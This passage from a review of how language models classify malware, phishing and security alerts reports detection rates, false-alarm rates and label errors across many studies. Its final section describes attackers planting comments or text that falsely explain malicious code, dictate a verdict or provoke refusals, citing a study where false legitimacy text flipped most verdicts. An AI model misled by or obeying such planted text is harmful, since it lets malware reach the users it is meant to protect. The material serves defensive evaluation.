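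The test was also much smaller than the paper's headline figure of 4,070 packages. To save money, the researchers drew 103 files for this task, only 10 of them malicious. At the usual 95% confidence limit, a model that finds all 10 could still miss about a quarter of malicious packages in general, and one that raises no false alarms on the 93 benign files could still have a false positive rate of 3%. That rate would produce about 230 false alarms among the 7,300 benign packages in the running example.

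The benign packages were unusually short. Ryan and colleagues started with 9,127, whose median length was 288 lines, and kept the 3,700 shortest that had at least 20 lines. The longest of these had 260 lines, which is still below the original median. They chose short packages to match the malicious ones, which had a median of 36 lines, and to fit the models' context windows. Matching the lengths prevents a model from using length as a clue. But long packages contain more harmless downloads and file writes that a model could mistake for malicious ones, so false alarms may be more common in a real registry.

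### Which behaviours the models miss and invent

In a second test, Ryan and colleagues gave the models all 370 malicious packages and asked what made them malicious. The models chose from 47 indicators, such as running a shell command or imitating a popular package's name, which the researchers grouped into seven categories. The average F1 score, with more weight on common labels, was 0.69 for categories and 0.48 for specific indicators. The models found 41% of the indicators present, and 70% of the indicators they reported were correct. A package often had eight or nine indicators. The models named exactly the right set in only 135 of 50,892 usable responses, but named at least one correct indicator in 92% of them.

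| Indicator | What it means | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Combosquatting | The name adds a word to a popular package's name | Missed 97% of the time |
| Decoy functionality | A working feature disguises the payload | Missed 88% of the time |
| Error suppression | The code hides failures from the user | Missed 81% of the time |
| Install-time execution | Code runs as soon as someone installs the package | Invented 12,109 times |
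| Payload dropper | The package downloads further malicious code | Invented 10,554 times |
| Binary dropper | The package downloads a compiled program | Invented 7,004 times |

Ryan and colleagues attribute the misses to a lack of outside information. For instance, to recognise an imitated package name, a model needs to know which packages are popular. The indicators that models invent involve familiar commands. A model that sees a download command may report a payload dropper even if the program fetches something harmless. About two thirds of the network-related categories that models reported were wrong.

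This explanation doesn't cover every case. The models missed 97% of dynamic module imports, where a program picks the code to load as it runs, and 98% of cases where a package switched off the security checks on its connections, though both are usually visible in the code. Some of the apparent errors came from mistakes in the answer key. For the package secretinspector, the key listed an attack that the author had commented out and so would never run, while the model identified a shell command that did run.

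The researchers tested whether five factors were linked to F1 on indicators: model size, context width, prompt style, temperature and code complexity, which they measured in lines. Only complexity had a clear link, with a rank correlation of −0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. Packages of more than 34 lines had an average F1 of 0.38, and shorter ones 0.47 to 0.49. Longer packages also contain more indicators to find, so the decline does not purely reflect how hard they are to read. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph-Guided Large Language Models* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline for verdicts, with models no newer than GPT-4o.

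Ryan and colleagues have too little data to support their advice that security teams should use small, cheap models because larger ones did no better. The correlation between model size and F1 was +0.43, larger than the one for code length, but with 12 models it could easily be due to chance. The calculation also left out GPT-4.1, by far the best model at giving verdicts, because its size is not public.

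### Dividing the work among agents

*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) got much better results from open-weight models of similar size by dividing the work. One model, the supervisor, reads the code, plans the investigation and revises the plan as results come in. It passes tasks to two smaller models. One decodes hidden code, and the other looks up web addresses and fetches whatever the package would download.

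Much of CHASE's design is meant to prevent hallucination. The models choose which tools to use, but ordinary programs do the exact work, such as decrypting a payload or running a fragment of code in isolation. Other tools are designed so that the models don't have to copy long random strings. Looking up a file on VirusTotal, for example, requires its hash, a fingerprint dozens of characters long. A model could easily get one character wrong, so CHASE's tool takes the file's web address and calculates the hash itself. Each smaller model also receives only the information for its current task instead of the whole conversation, which makes an invented claim less likely to spread.

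In one case, the supervisor found an encoded command in the installation script of a package called libstrreplacecpu. The first assistant decoded it and found a Dropbox address. The supervisor then skipped its remaining planned work on the command and sent the address to the second assistant, which reported that seven security vendors had flagged it.

Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 benign packages. It flagged 492 of the malicious ones, and the other eight reached a 20-minute time limit. Counting those as misses gives a recall of 98.4%. Among the benign packages, it flagged two and ran out of time on 25. The reported false positive rate of 0.08% doesn't count the timeouts. If an operator sent both flagged and timed-out packages to a person, that person would have to review 27 benign packages, or 1.1%. Retrying the timed-out packages first would reduce this work, since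 every one of them got a correct verdict within three attempts.

At the base rate of the running example, CHASE would catch 98 of the 100 malicious packages and raise about 6 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. But its false-alarm rate is uncertain because it was calculated from only two false alarms. The true rate could be close to 0.3%, which would mean about 21 false alarms and a precision of 82%.

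CHASE reads only setup.py, \_\_init\_\_.py and the Python files that \_\_init\_\_.py imports. Setup.py runs during installation, and \_\_init\_\_.py runs when a program loads the package. An earlier survey found that 87.6% of malicious packages launch their attack at one of these two stages, so CHASE may miss the other 12.4%. Every package in the test had both setup.py and \_\_init\_\_.py, so the results don't cover packages missing either file. Reading so few files can also cause false alarms. One benign package ran a file called version.py to find its own version number. CHASE had not read version.py and mistook this insecure practice for a malicious one.

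CHASE may also have had an advantage in this test because the malicious packages came from a public collection. A web search or VirusTotal lookup could return existing reports about the same attack. A package uploaded an hour ago would have no such reports.

On the same 3,000 packages, MalGuard, a trained classifier, had a recall of 92.2% and a precision of 97.2%. GuardDog, which uses hand-written rules, caught 85.4% of the malicious packages but raised 206 false alarms. Some of the packages that MalGuard missed hid their function calls or wrote the payload to a new file before running it. A classifier that analyses only the original code cannot examine such a payload, but CHASE can decode it.

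### Better design or better models?

Toda and Mori conclude that reliability comes from the design of the system, not from better models. Their direct evidence is weak. They compared CHASE with a single model that had the same tools, but they report results for only a few packages, on which the single model repeated itself, hallucinated or produced no answer.

Newer evidence from Noirot Ferrand and colleagues partly contradicts this. On their 512 large npm files, they compared a single plain request with a workflow in which the model gives a verdict, criticises it and then picks the best report. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the longer workflow reduced the share of malicious files missed from 34.9% to 28.3%, but cost eight times as much. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised the share from 34.3% to 40.4%. The researchers regard the extra stages as a leftover from when models were weaker.

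Preparing the files helped more. CASHEWS, the program they built, decodes hidden code, removes parts that cannot affect the verdict and shortens long strings. If a file is still too large, it sends the model only the three most suspicious parts. All three models could then analyse every file with one plain request, and the share of malicious files they missed fell to between 15.7% and 21.1%. They still missed some files because the payload was in the fourth most suspicious part. All four researchers work with Socket, a company that sells a package scanner. Both studies support using ordinary software to decode files, but the case for having models criticise one another is weaker.

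Another approach is to run the package and have the model judge a record of what it did. *PyFEX* (2026) reports the most realistic test of this, using packages uploaded to PyPI over 90 days from August 2025. The system flagged 222 packages, and the researchers confirmed that 212 were malicious, a precision of 95.5% at the registry's real base rate. In eight of the ten false alarms, the model's written reasoning was correct, but it still labelled the package malicious. A second program that compared the reasoning with the label might have caught those errors. The system's recall is unknown because nobody checked all the packages it passed, but PyPI's security team removed some that the system had labelled benign, including tools for guessing passwords by brute force.

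Running a package produces evidence only about the code that runs. *Preflight* (2026), which also runs packages, raised no false alarms on 100 benign ones. Its verdict on a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, was clean when the test program acted as a client and malicious when the test program started the package's proxy server, which contained the attack.

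### Project Ire and its validator

Compiled programs lack the names and structure that make source code readable. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a system that tries to work out what such a program does with no information about where it came from. It has five steps:

1. Reverse-engineering tools identify the type of file, its structure and the parts worth examining.
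2. Other tools, including angr and Ghidra, rebuild the control flow graph, a map of the orders in which parts of the program can run.
3. A language model works through the important functions, calls further tools to analyse them, and adds each result to a log called the chain of evidence.
4. A validator compares the claims in the model's report with that log, drawing on statements written by Microsoft's reverse engineers.
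5. The system writes a final report and labels the file malicious or benign.

In one test, the system correctly identified a file as a tool for shutting down antivirus software, but it also described another function as a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and the final report included a note that the assumption could not be fully validated. The fault was in the decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, and Microsoft later corrected its rules.

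According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the validator stops the report from claiming more than the evidence supports. This should reduce invented explanations and perhaps false alarms. It is unlikely to raise recall much, because it checks claims the model has already made and cannot find a malicious function the model never examined. Microsoft has not said how accurate the system is without the validator.

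Microsoft reports two tests. The last row of the table is a calculation from the other three.

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Share of files that were malicious | about 54% | about 55% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers have used, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify, all created after the models' training data ended. About 2,200 of these files must have been malicious, and the system caught fewer than 600 of them. It also wrongly flagged about 70 benign files.

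The tests differed in several ways. The drivers were publicly known, so the models may have seen descriptions of some of them during training, whereas the hard files were too new for that. The hard files were also the ones left after other tools had removed everything they could recognise, and they were probably not all drivers. Microsoft's figures don't separate the effects of these differences.

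Project Ire's recall depends on which files it examines. If it examined every file that reached Microsoft, its recall would probably lie between the two figures, because many of those files would be easy. If it examines only the files that other tools leave behind, 0.26 is the better estimate of what it adds. A test on famous malware doesn't measure recall in either case. Precision dropped by only 9 percentage points, so a report that gave precision alone would hide most of the fall in recall.

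### Scripts, decompiled code and machine code

*Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Topolovec and colleagues, tested five open-weight models on the source code of 200 benign and 196 malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 92%, but the models made different kinds of error. Mixtral flagged only 1.5% of the benign scripts but missed 14.3% of the malicious ones, while Gemma 3 missed only 2.6% of the malicious scripts but flagged 28.1% of the benign ones. Four of the five models were more accurate than Graphite, a trained classifier with an accuracy of 87.7%.

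The models did worse on long scripts and on scripts whose malicious part came near the end. All five models passed as harmless the same four scripts that the dataset labelled malicious. These scripts did things an administrator might also do, such as listing user accounts, taking screenshots or changing the dates on files. On average, 18% of antivirus engines flagged these four, compared with 40% for the malicious scripts as a whole, so their labels may be wrong.

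Wang and colleagues also gave the models an explanation of which recorded events had most influenced a trained classifier, but this did not help most of the models find the malicious lines. The classifier had learned from events that Windows logs while a script runs, and the researchers suggest that these were hard to relate to the source code. A classifier's evidence may therefore be of little use to a language model that is given a different kind of input.

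In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) used Ghidra to turn compiled Windows programs into C code and asked models to judge whether it was malicious. On files from 2017, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80.1% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.2% and Llama 3.3 48.1%. XGBoost, a trained classifier that combines many small decision trees, reached 98.5%. Length was again a problem. One 187-kilobyte program became 2.5 megabytes of text, and the researchers had to leave out many files that were too long for the models.

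They then tested files from 2025, after training Gemini further on 200 of the older ones. For the benign files, they chose drivers and system utilities because these behave somewhat like malware.

| | Malware caught, of 120 | False alarms, of 28 | Accuracy from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 4 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra training | 101 | 6 | 83.1% |
| XGBoost | 106 | 4 | 87.8% |

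XGBoost was the most accurate of the three tested, at 87.8% by Chawla and Prasad's own counts. They report about 74%, however, and conclude that traditional classifiers perform poorly on new malware. XGBoost's accuracy fell on newer files, but so did the accuracy of Gemini without extra training. The test included only 28 benign files, too few to measure the rate of false alarms reliably.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors, hidden ways for an attacker to get in, to open-source server programs and compiled them. For most tasks, the model had to detect the backdoor and give its location. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 49% of the tasks. Across the models they tested, 28% of the answers on clean programs reported a problem that did not exist.

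Two of the failures were a missed backdoor and a false alarm. In one program, a backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the line that did this but assumed it was a normal feature and never checked where the command came from. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a clean program ran one of its settings as a command, but the source code showed that the program only read the setting as a number.

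A model that detects almost no backdoors can still have a low false positive rate. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the ranking for the same benchmark, gives GPT-5.4 a score of 2% on finding backdoors at its default setting. Yet Quesma found that GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time on one clean web server, as did 19 of the other 25 models. GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting did better, finding 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the model's real false positive rate could be well above zero.

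### Doubts about the labels

Errors in a test's labels cause correct verdicts to be scored as wrong and wrong verdicts as correct. In a bachelor's thesis, *LLM-driven Malware Analysis across Code Representations*, Folkertsma (2026) found an extreme case in SBAN, a dataset that holds each program as source code, assembly code (a readable form of machine code) and binary code. In the part Folkertsma examined, 20.5% of the entries had a placeholder such as "paste your full source code here" instead of source code. Many of these entries still had a label and a written justification, which a language model had invented.

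Folkertsma then asked a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, to check 1,000 of the remaining entries against their source code. It judged 59% of the labels wrong, including about 98% of the malware labels. (One sentence in the thesis states this the wrong way round.) The original files may well have been malicious. The model judged only that the source code in the dataset did not support the label, and it could be mistaken. After processing more than 10,000 entries, Folkertsma had 121 malware samples that passed the check.

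The thesis concludes that models detect malware much better in source code than in binary code. That is plausible, since they are trained on far more source code, but the experiment favours this result. The model being tested had also chosen the samples by reading their source code, so it had already classified the source versions in line with their labels. The model also detected malware less well in binary code than in assembly code. This comparison is more convincing, because the model had seen neither version when choosing the samples.

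Antivirus results are often used as labels, but they also contain errors. VirusTotal (2025) reports that antivirus engines flagged 67 of the Apple program files in the October 2025 test. Thirty of these were false alarms from Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft corrected after VirusTotal reported them. A researcher using the engines' results as labels would have counted the model's correct verdicts on those 30 files as misses.

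### How far tests lag behind the models

The tests in this section do not include the strongest models available in December 2026. The best model Ryan and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1, from 2025, and Chawla and Prasad used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models in Quesma's ranking are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most recent models with published results on malicious packages are GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested. They chose these cheaper models because a registry could afford to run them on a large scale.

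*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced a related test of stronger models, SRE-Bench, which measures how well they can work out what a compiled program does. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 fully solved 26.9%. According to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), experts wrote the benchmark's 19 programs specially for it, so that no model could have seen them in training, and the programs are protected with more than ten methods of resisting analysis. Malware is one of the five kinds of program included. SRE-Bench does not test verdicts, and a model may not need to understand a program fully to see that it is malicious. Still, the scores suggest that well-protected programs remained difficult to analyze in August 2026.

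Older results probably understate what current models can do. On Quesma's benchmark, the best score rose from 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 49% for Claude Opus 4.6 less than a year later. But GPT-5.4 at its highest setting found 18% of the backdoors, while the older GPT-5.2 Codex found 46%. An operator who switches to a newer model therefore needs to measure recall and false positive rate again, preferably on recent files that people have checked.

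## How reliable are verdicts on emails, websites and security alerts?

An email usually fits easily into a model's context window, so length rarely makes the verdict unreliable the way it does with software. Missing information is a harder problem, because whether a request for payment is fraudulent depends on who sent it, and the text may not show that. In most published tests, models catch nearly all phishing (messages that imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money) but also flag a lot of legitimate mail.

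### Phishing in four languages

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on a public collection of emails. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails, the models were right 95%, 94% and 88% of the time. The researchers then built a smaller set with a more realistic mix of the two and translated it into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. After removing unusable emails, they had 170 safe and 9 phishing emails in each language.

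Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model in English, at 97.2%, but a program that called every email safe would have been right 95.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 8 of the 9 phishing emails and flagged 4 safe ones, so its precision was only 66.7%.

| False positive rate | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
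| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 44.1% |

In Bangla, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all nine phishing emails but also flagged 52 safe ones, so its precision fell to 14.8%. An operator who chose it for its English results would have had more than twice as many false alarms in Bangla as one who chose GPT-4o.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' weakness in other languages, but the translation may also have contributed. Translated emails may contain more bad grammar, a familiar sign of phishing that two of the study's three prompts told the models to look for. A test on emails originally written in Bangla would separate the two causes. The recall figures are very uncertain because each phishing email counts for 11 percentage points, but the increase from 4 false alarms to 52 is far too large to be chance.

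In another test, on 180 safe and 20 phishing emails in English, precision ranged from 34% to 84% depending on the model and prompt. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper also reports recalls of 0.975 and 0.875, which are impossible for a single run on 20 phishing emails.

### Newer models and different instructions

Models from 2026 easily detect old phishing emails. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on phishing emails from long-standing public collections, and all six caught every one. However, the scoring was lenient, because a model that archived or ignored a phishing email got credit for detecting it, even if the model thought the email was just junk.

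The models may also have seen these emails in training. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, noticed that models sometimes recognised messages from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail is in many test collections. They removed those messages, but all their remaining legitimate emails came from Enron and all their phishing emails from elsewhere, so a model could have scored well by telling the sources apart.

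Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, had a language model write new emails instead of using old ones. The test used 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. The phishing emails contained real malicious links, many hosted on trusted services such as Google Docs. Eleven models had to decide whether to follow or block the link in each email, and Litvak varied the standing instructions that described the model's role.

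| Instructions | Phishing missed (average of 11 models) | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and convenience | 30% | 30% |
| Only the task itself | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

None of the general instructions kept both missed phishing and false alarms low. The choice of instructions could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4o mini, for example, missed under 1% of the phishing with the security-first instructions and 97% with the efficiency-first ones. Averaged over six general instructions, GPT-5.2 and the two Claude 4.5 models caught about 95 to 97% of the phishing but blocked 52 to 81% of the legitimate mail. Gemini 3 Flash blocked only 11% of the legitimate mail but caught only 62% of the phishing.

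Litvak got much better results with a specific rule, which told the models to check whether the link led to the same domain as the sender's address. Using the version of this rule that worked best for it, GPT-5.2 caught 93.4% of the phishing and blocked 2.0% of the legitimate mail.

The test favoured the rule because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. They match less often in ordinary mail, where a colleague may share a Google Docs link or a calendar invitation may lead to Zoom. Of 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89. If a fifth of a company's legitimate mail had mismatched domains, GPT-4o mini's false positive rate would be about 17%, compared with 3.8% in the main test.

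Litvak left out the slower reasoning models because few operators would pay to run them on every message. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) also tested some fast models, using 740 phishing and 760 legitimate emails. On average, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick caught about 94% of the phishing emails with a precision of about 68%, which implies that they flagged roughly 44% of the legitimate emails. A fourth system, a decision model that returns a label and a confidence value instead of text, flagged 38% of them.

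The four systems did not see the body of any email. They received only the sender, the subject line, the length, counts of features such as spelling errors, and a score for urgency. That may be too little information for anyone to separate phishing from other emails well. The test therefore shows how the systems perform when a filter passes on only a summary of each message, and it probably understates how well the same models would do with the full text. Malik and colleagues also don't know how the person who published the emails decided which were phishing.

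### From one collection of emails to another

A model's results may not carry over to a different company's mail, but Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) found that three systems' scores varied little across five email collections in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4's F1 ranged from 0.950 to 0.974, Llama 3 8B's from 0.939 to 0.960, and that of DeBERTa, a trained classifier, from 0.906 to 0.935.

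The way the researchers prepared the emails may have hidden larger differences. They replaced every link and email address with a placeholder, so the models could not apply Litvak's rule or be misled by it. Two of the collections, Enron-Spam and CSDMC2010, were originally made to test spam filters, and a lot of spam is advertising. A model that flags advertising as phishing would do well on these collections but would also flag a company's legitimate newsletters.

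Small edits to the emails affected verdicts more than the choice of email collection did. When Ganiuly and Smaiyl replaced words with synonyms and altered the punctuation, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 9% of emails. It had misjudged only 3.4% of the originals, so more than 5% of the emails must have gone from a right verdict to a wrong one.

Some messages can't be identified as scams or clean from their text alone. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 2,742 messages as scam, clean or uncertain. They labelled 29% "uncertain" because even an expert could not decide without knowing the sender or where a link led. The best of nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose the right label about 65% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "scam". A newer model might separate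 scams from clean messages better, but if it has to choose between those two labels, it can only guess on the uncertain ones.

### What a model sees of a website

A web address alone is poor evidence. When Litvak gave models only the links, without the emails, they flagged 33% of the harmless ones, often citing signs of phishing that were not there.

*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) describes a system that collects three kinds of evidence for the model from the page itself: its scripts, what those scripts do when they run, and the text a visitor sees. The scripts may contain a function that records keystrokes, and running them may reveal a hidden form that sends a password to another site. The system runs inside the user's browser because some phishing pages look for signs of a scanner, such as the absence of mouse movements, and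 show scanners a harmless decoy. A model can correctly judge the decoy benign while the visitor gets the phishing page.

The largest of these website tests, reported in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), gave six models each site's address, HTML code and a screenshot. GPT flagged 93.9% of the phishing sites and called 0.95% benign. It flagged 2.9% of the benign sites and answered "uncertain" on another 22.2%, so a person reviewing both groups would have to check about a quarter of the benign sites. Gemini flagged 90.5% of the phishing sites and 6.2% of the benign ones.

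VL2, a smaller open model, called 52.5% of 19,131 phishing sites benign and answered "uncertain" on only 53. An operator can recheck the sites GPT marks as uncertain, but VL2 gives the phishing sites it misses the same verdict as harmless ones, so a second stage would have to check every site it called benign.

Small models may also fail to give a usable answer. In the email test by Eilertsen and colleagues, Qwen 7B was right on 44% of emails with a plain prompt and on 2% when the prompt included examples. The other three models were right on 90% or more. Some of Qwen 7B's lowest scores came from answers in the wrong format.

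Companies still have reasons to use small models, which they can run on their own computers to keep data private. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (Goldenits, König and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found that they did worse than the best commercial ones. To save computing time, the researchers kept at most 5% of each page's HTML, giving priority to links, images and descriptions of the page. They left out the page's address, which is a serious loss because a phishing page can copy a bank's login page almost exactly but cannot use the bank's address.

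Goldenits and colleagues used 500 phishing and 500 benign sites. They argue that the real proportion of phishing sites doesn't matter because a language model judges each site separately. Their argument holds for recall and the false positive rate, but not for precision.

### Alert triage

Triage means deciding whether a security alert is a real attack or a false alarm. If the attack is real, analysts then investigate what the attacker did.

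*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test of both tasks with 51 scenarios. Each scenario has a system log that records which programs ran, which files they used and which computers they contacted. The researchers produced 25 of the scenarios by carrying out known attacks and ordinary work on their own machines, and took the other 26 from a public dataset by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In five of the harmless scenarios, a detector had raised a false alarm.

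Most logs were too long for the models, so the researchers split them into 400-line chunks. The table shows the triage results summed across both groups of scenarios.

| Model | Attack scenarios caught, of 10 | Harmless chunks flagged, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 15 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12 (7%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 24 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 133 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 134 (81%) |

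The recall figures for the two Gemini models mean very little, because a model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of the log, even one that has nothing to do with the attack. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would get credit for more than 99.9% of attacks with five-chunk logs.

The false positive rates are also hard to interpret because they are measured per chunk, while an analyst has to deal with whole alerts. The harmless chunks in the DARPA logs came from ten harmless scenarios, and GPT-5 flagged 12 of these chunks. The 12 could all belong to one scenario or be spread across all ten, so GPT-5's false positive rate per alert on these logs could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

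In the investigation tasks, results depended heavily on what the model had to find. GPT-5 found all seven cases of data theft and made three false reports. But it found only 2 of 24 cases of lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one computer to take control of another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on lateral movement, with 12 of 24, but it also made 41 false reports.

The researchers examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. GPT-5, for example, treated a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat as suspicious because its name suggested that it deleted security logs. Errors shared this widely were rare. About 350 other false alarms came from only one or two models.

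More specific instructions reduced false alarms in some tasks. The researchers rewrote the prompts to describe the attacker's likely behaviour and, for data theft, to exclude common harmless events such as creating temporary files. GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.62 on data theft and from 0.12 to 0.58 on persistence, the ways an attacker keeps access to a computer. These gains may overstate the benefit, because the researchers used false alarms from some of the test scenarios to write the new prompts. For triage, they found nothing specific to clarify, and the new prompt improved Llama 4 Maverick's results but worsened Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

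### Choosing a model for a security team

*Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) describes a test of newer models by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Talos compared 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. Each model examined 80,054 log records and gave a score from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). Talos chose this task because it requires many of the same skills as an investigation and is easy to score.

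More reasoning cost more but did not reliably improve scores. Talos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.75 at its "xhigh" setting, 90.0 at "max" and 96.25 at "ultra", while GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell with each increase in effort. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a test of malware analysis and threat intelligence, also found no large gain from reasoning models.

The role given in the prompt also affected the score, with a median of 43 for a threat hunter and 31 for a detection engineer. Some models often gave no usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the required format in 15 of 29 attempts at its highest setting. In early trials, safety filters blocked 21 of 31 attempts by Anthropic's Fable, even though Talos had an account with relaxed limits for security work.

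Talos recommends that security teams run their own tests and record cost, speed, consistency and failures as well as quality. This is good advice, but its own scores are little evidence of how well a model triages alerts. All the records were synthetic, so a model that always answered "synthetic" would have scored 100. A team that copied the method would need to include real logs, or harmless alerts if it were testing triage, to find out whether a high-scoring model can distinguish them from synthetic logs or malicious alerts.

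### What an alert leaves out

An alert describes an event but usually not the circumstances that explain it. Splunk's *Defending in the post-Mythos Era* lists questions that security teams still have to answer, including what is normal in their company, which systems are exposed and whose accounts are involved. Splunk sells software for this work, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, but the independent evidence supports its claim.

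Suppose an alert reports that an administrator's account started PowerShell at 2 a.m. and connected to an unknown address. At one company, the cause is a backup job that an employee set up last week, while at another, an attacker has stolen the password. If the two alerts are identical, the model will probably give the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. Its reasoning may be sound in both cases, since the event does resemble an attack. To tell them apart, it would have to check the list of scheduled jobs or ask an employee.

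Of the 19 false alarms that Anand and colleagues examined, four involved activity that was hard to label without outside information, such as turning off a system integrity check or changing Outlook's spam settings. DARPA had labelled this activity benign, but another security team might have wanted to investigate it. Most of the DARPA scenarios also covered a minute or less. If a scheduled task called "clear_logs" appears in such a short log, the model has no evidence of whether it has run every night for a year.

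Missing evidence can also hide attacks. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may produce the same record as the password's owner, so a model that relies on that record could reasonably close the alert. Some systems therefore let the model search other logs before it decides, as in the test environment by Tsegai and colleagues. Searching helps only if the company kept the relevant records and the model searches for them.

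### Which errors matter most

False alarms are the main problem for email, but their number depends on the instructions given to the model. Suppose an office receives 10,000 emails a day, 100 of them phishing. At the error rates of GPT-5.2's best result in Litvak's test, the office would lose 198 legitimate emails a day and let through about 7 phishing emails. A blocked email may be an order or invoice that nobody knows to look for, and a single missed phishing email may give an attacker an employee's password. Moving suspicious mail to a folder that the recipient can check would reduce the harm from false alarms.

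For websites, the main error depends on the model. Based on GPT's results, someone who opened 100 unfamiliar but harmless sites would get about 3 false warnings and 22 "uncertain" verdicts. If the browser showed a warning for every uncertain verdict, people would learn to ignore the warnings, but if it showed none, some phishing would get through. With VL2, the visitor would get no warning on more than half of phishing sites.

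False alarms on security alerts take up the time that triage is supposed to save. Without a model, a team that gets 200 false alerts a day and spends 10 minutes on each would need about 33 hours to review them. If each alert fits in one chunk, a model with GPT-5's false positive rate would reduce this to 3 hours, while one with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would reduce it only to 27. But analysts save this time by not reviewing the alerts that the model dismisses, and GPT-5 mini, which had the lowest false positive rate, missed three of the ten attacks.

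## Do verdicts hold when the content is written to mislead the model?

Attackers gain when a classifier labels their malware or phishing benign, whereas nobody gains from a mistake in most classification tasks, such as reading handwritten addresses. Attackers may also know that a language model will read what they write, so they can write it to mislead the model. High accuracy on past samples therefore does not guarantee that such attempts will rarely work.

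Suppose a scanner catches 95% of ordinary malware but only 40% of malware written to mislead it. If 1% of the malware samples in a test are written to mislead it, the scanner's measured recall will be about 94%. If half of all attackers then adopt the technique, recall will fall to 67.5%, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

Attackers interfere with a model's verdict in three main ways. They may give suspicious behaviour a false innocent explanation, tell the model what to conclude, or include text meant to make it refuse the task. A comment in a program can do any of these without affecting how the program runs. The model is vulnerable because it receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream of words, with no dependable boundary between them.

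### Laboratory results

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how false claims of legitimacy affect models' verdicts. The researchers used software to extract the evidence a model would normally see, such as text strings and the names of system functions, from 50 malicious Windows programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of them malicious. The researchers then added text that falsely presented each program as a legitimate product, left its executable code unchanged, and asked three models for verdicts on those 35.

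| Verdict on the altered programs | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

When the added text instead ordered Gemini to give a benign verdict, Gemini did so for none of the 35. A model that resists direct orders may still be misled by a false explanation.

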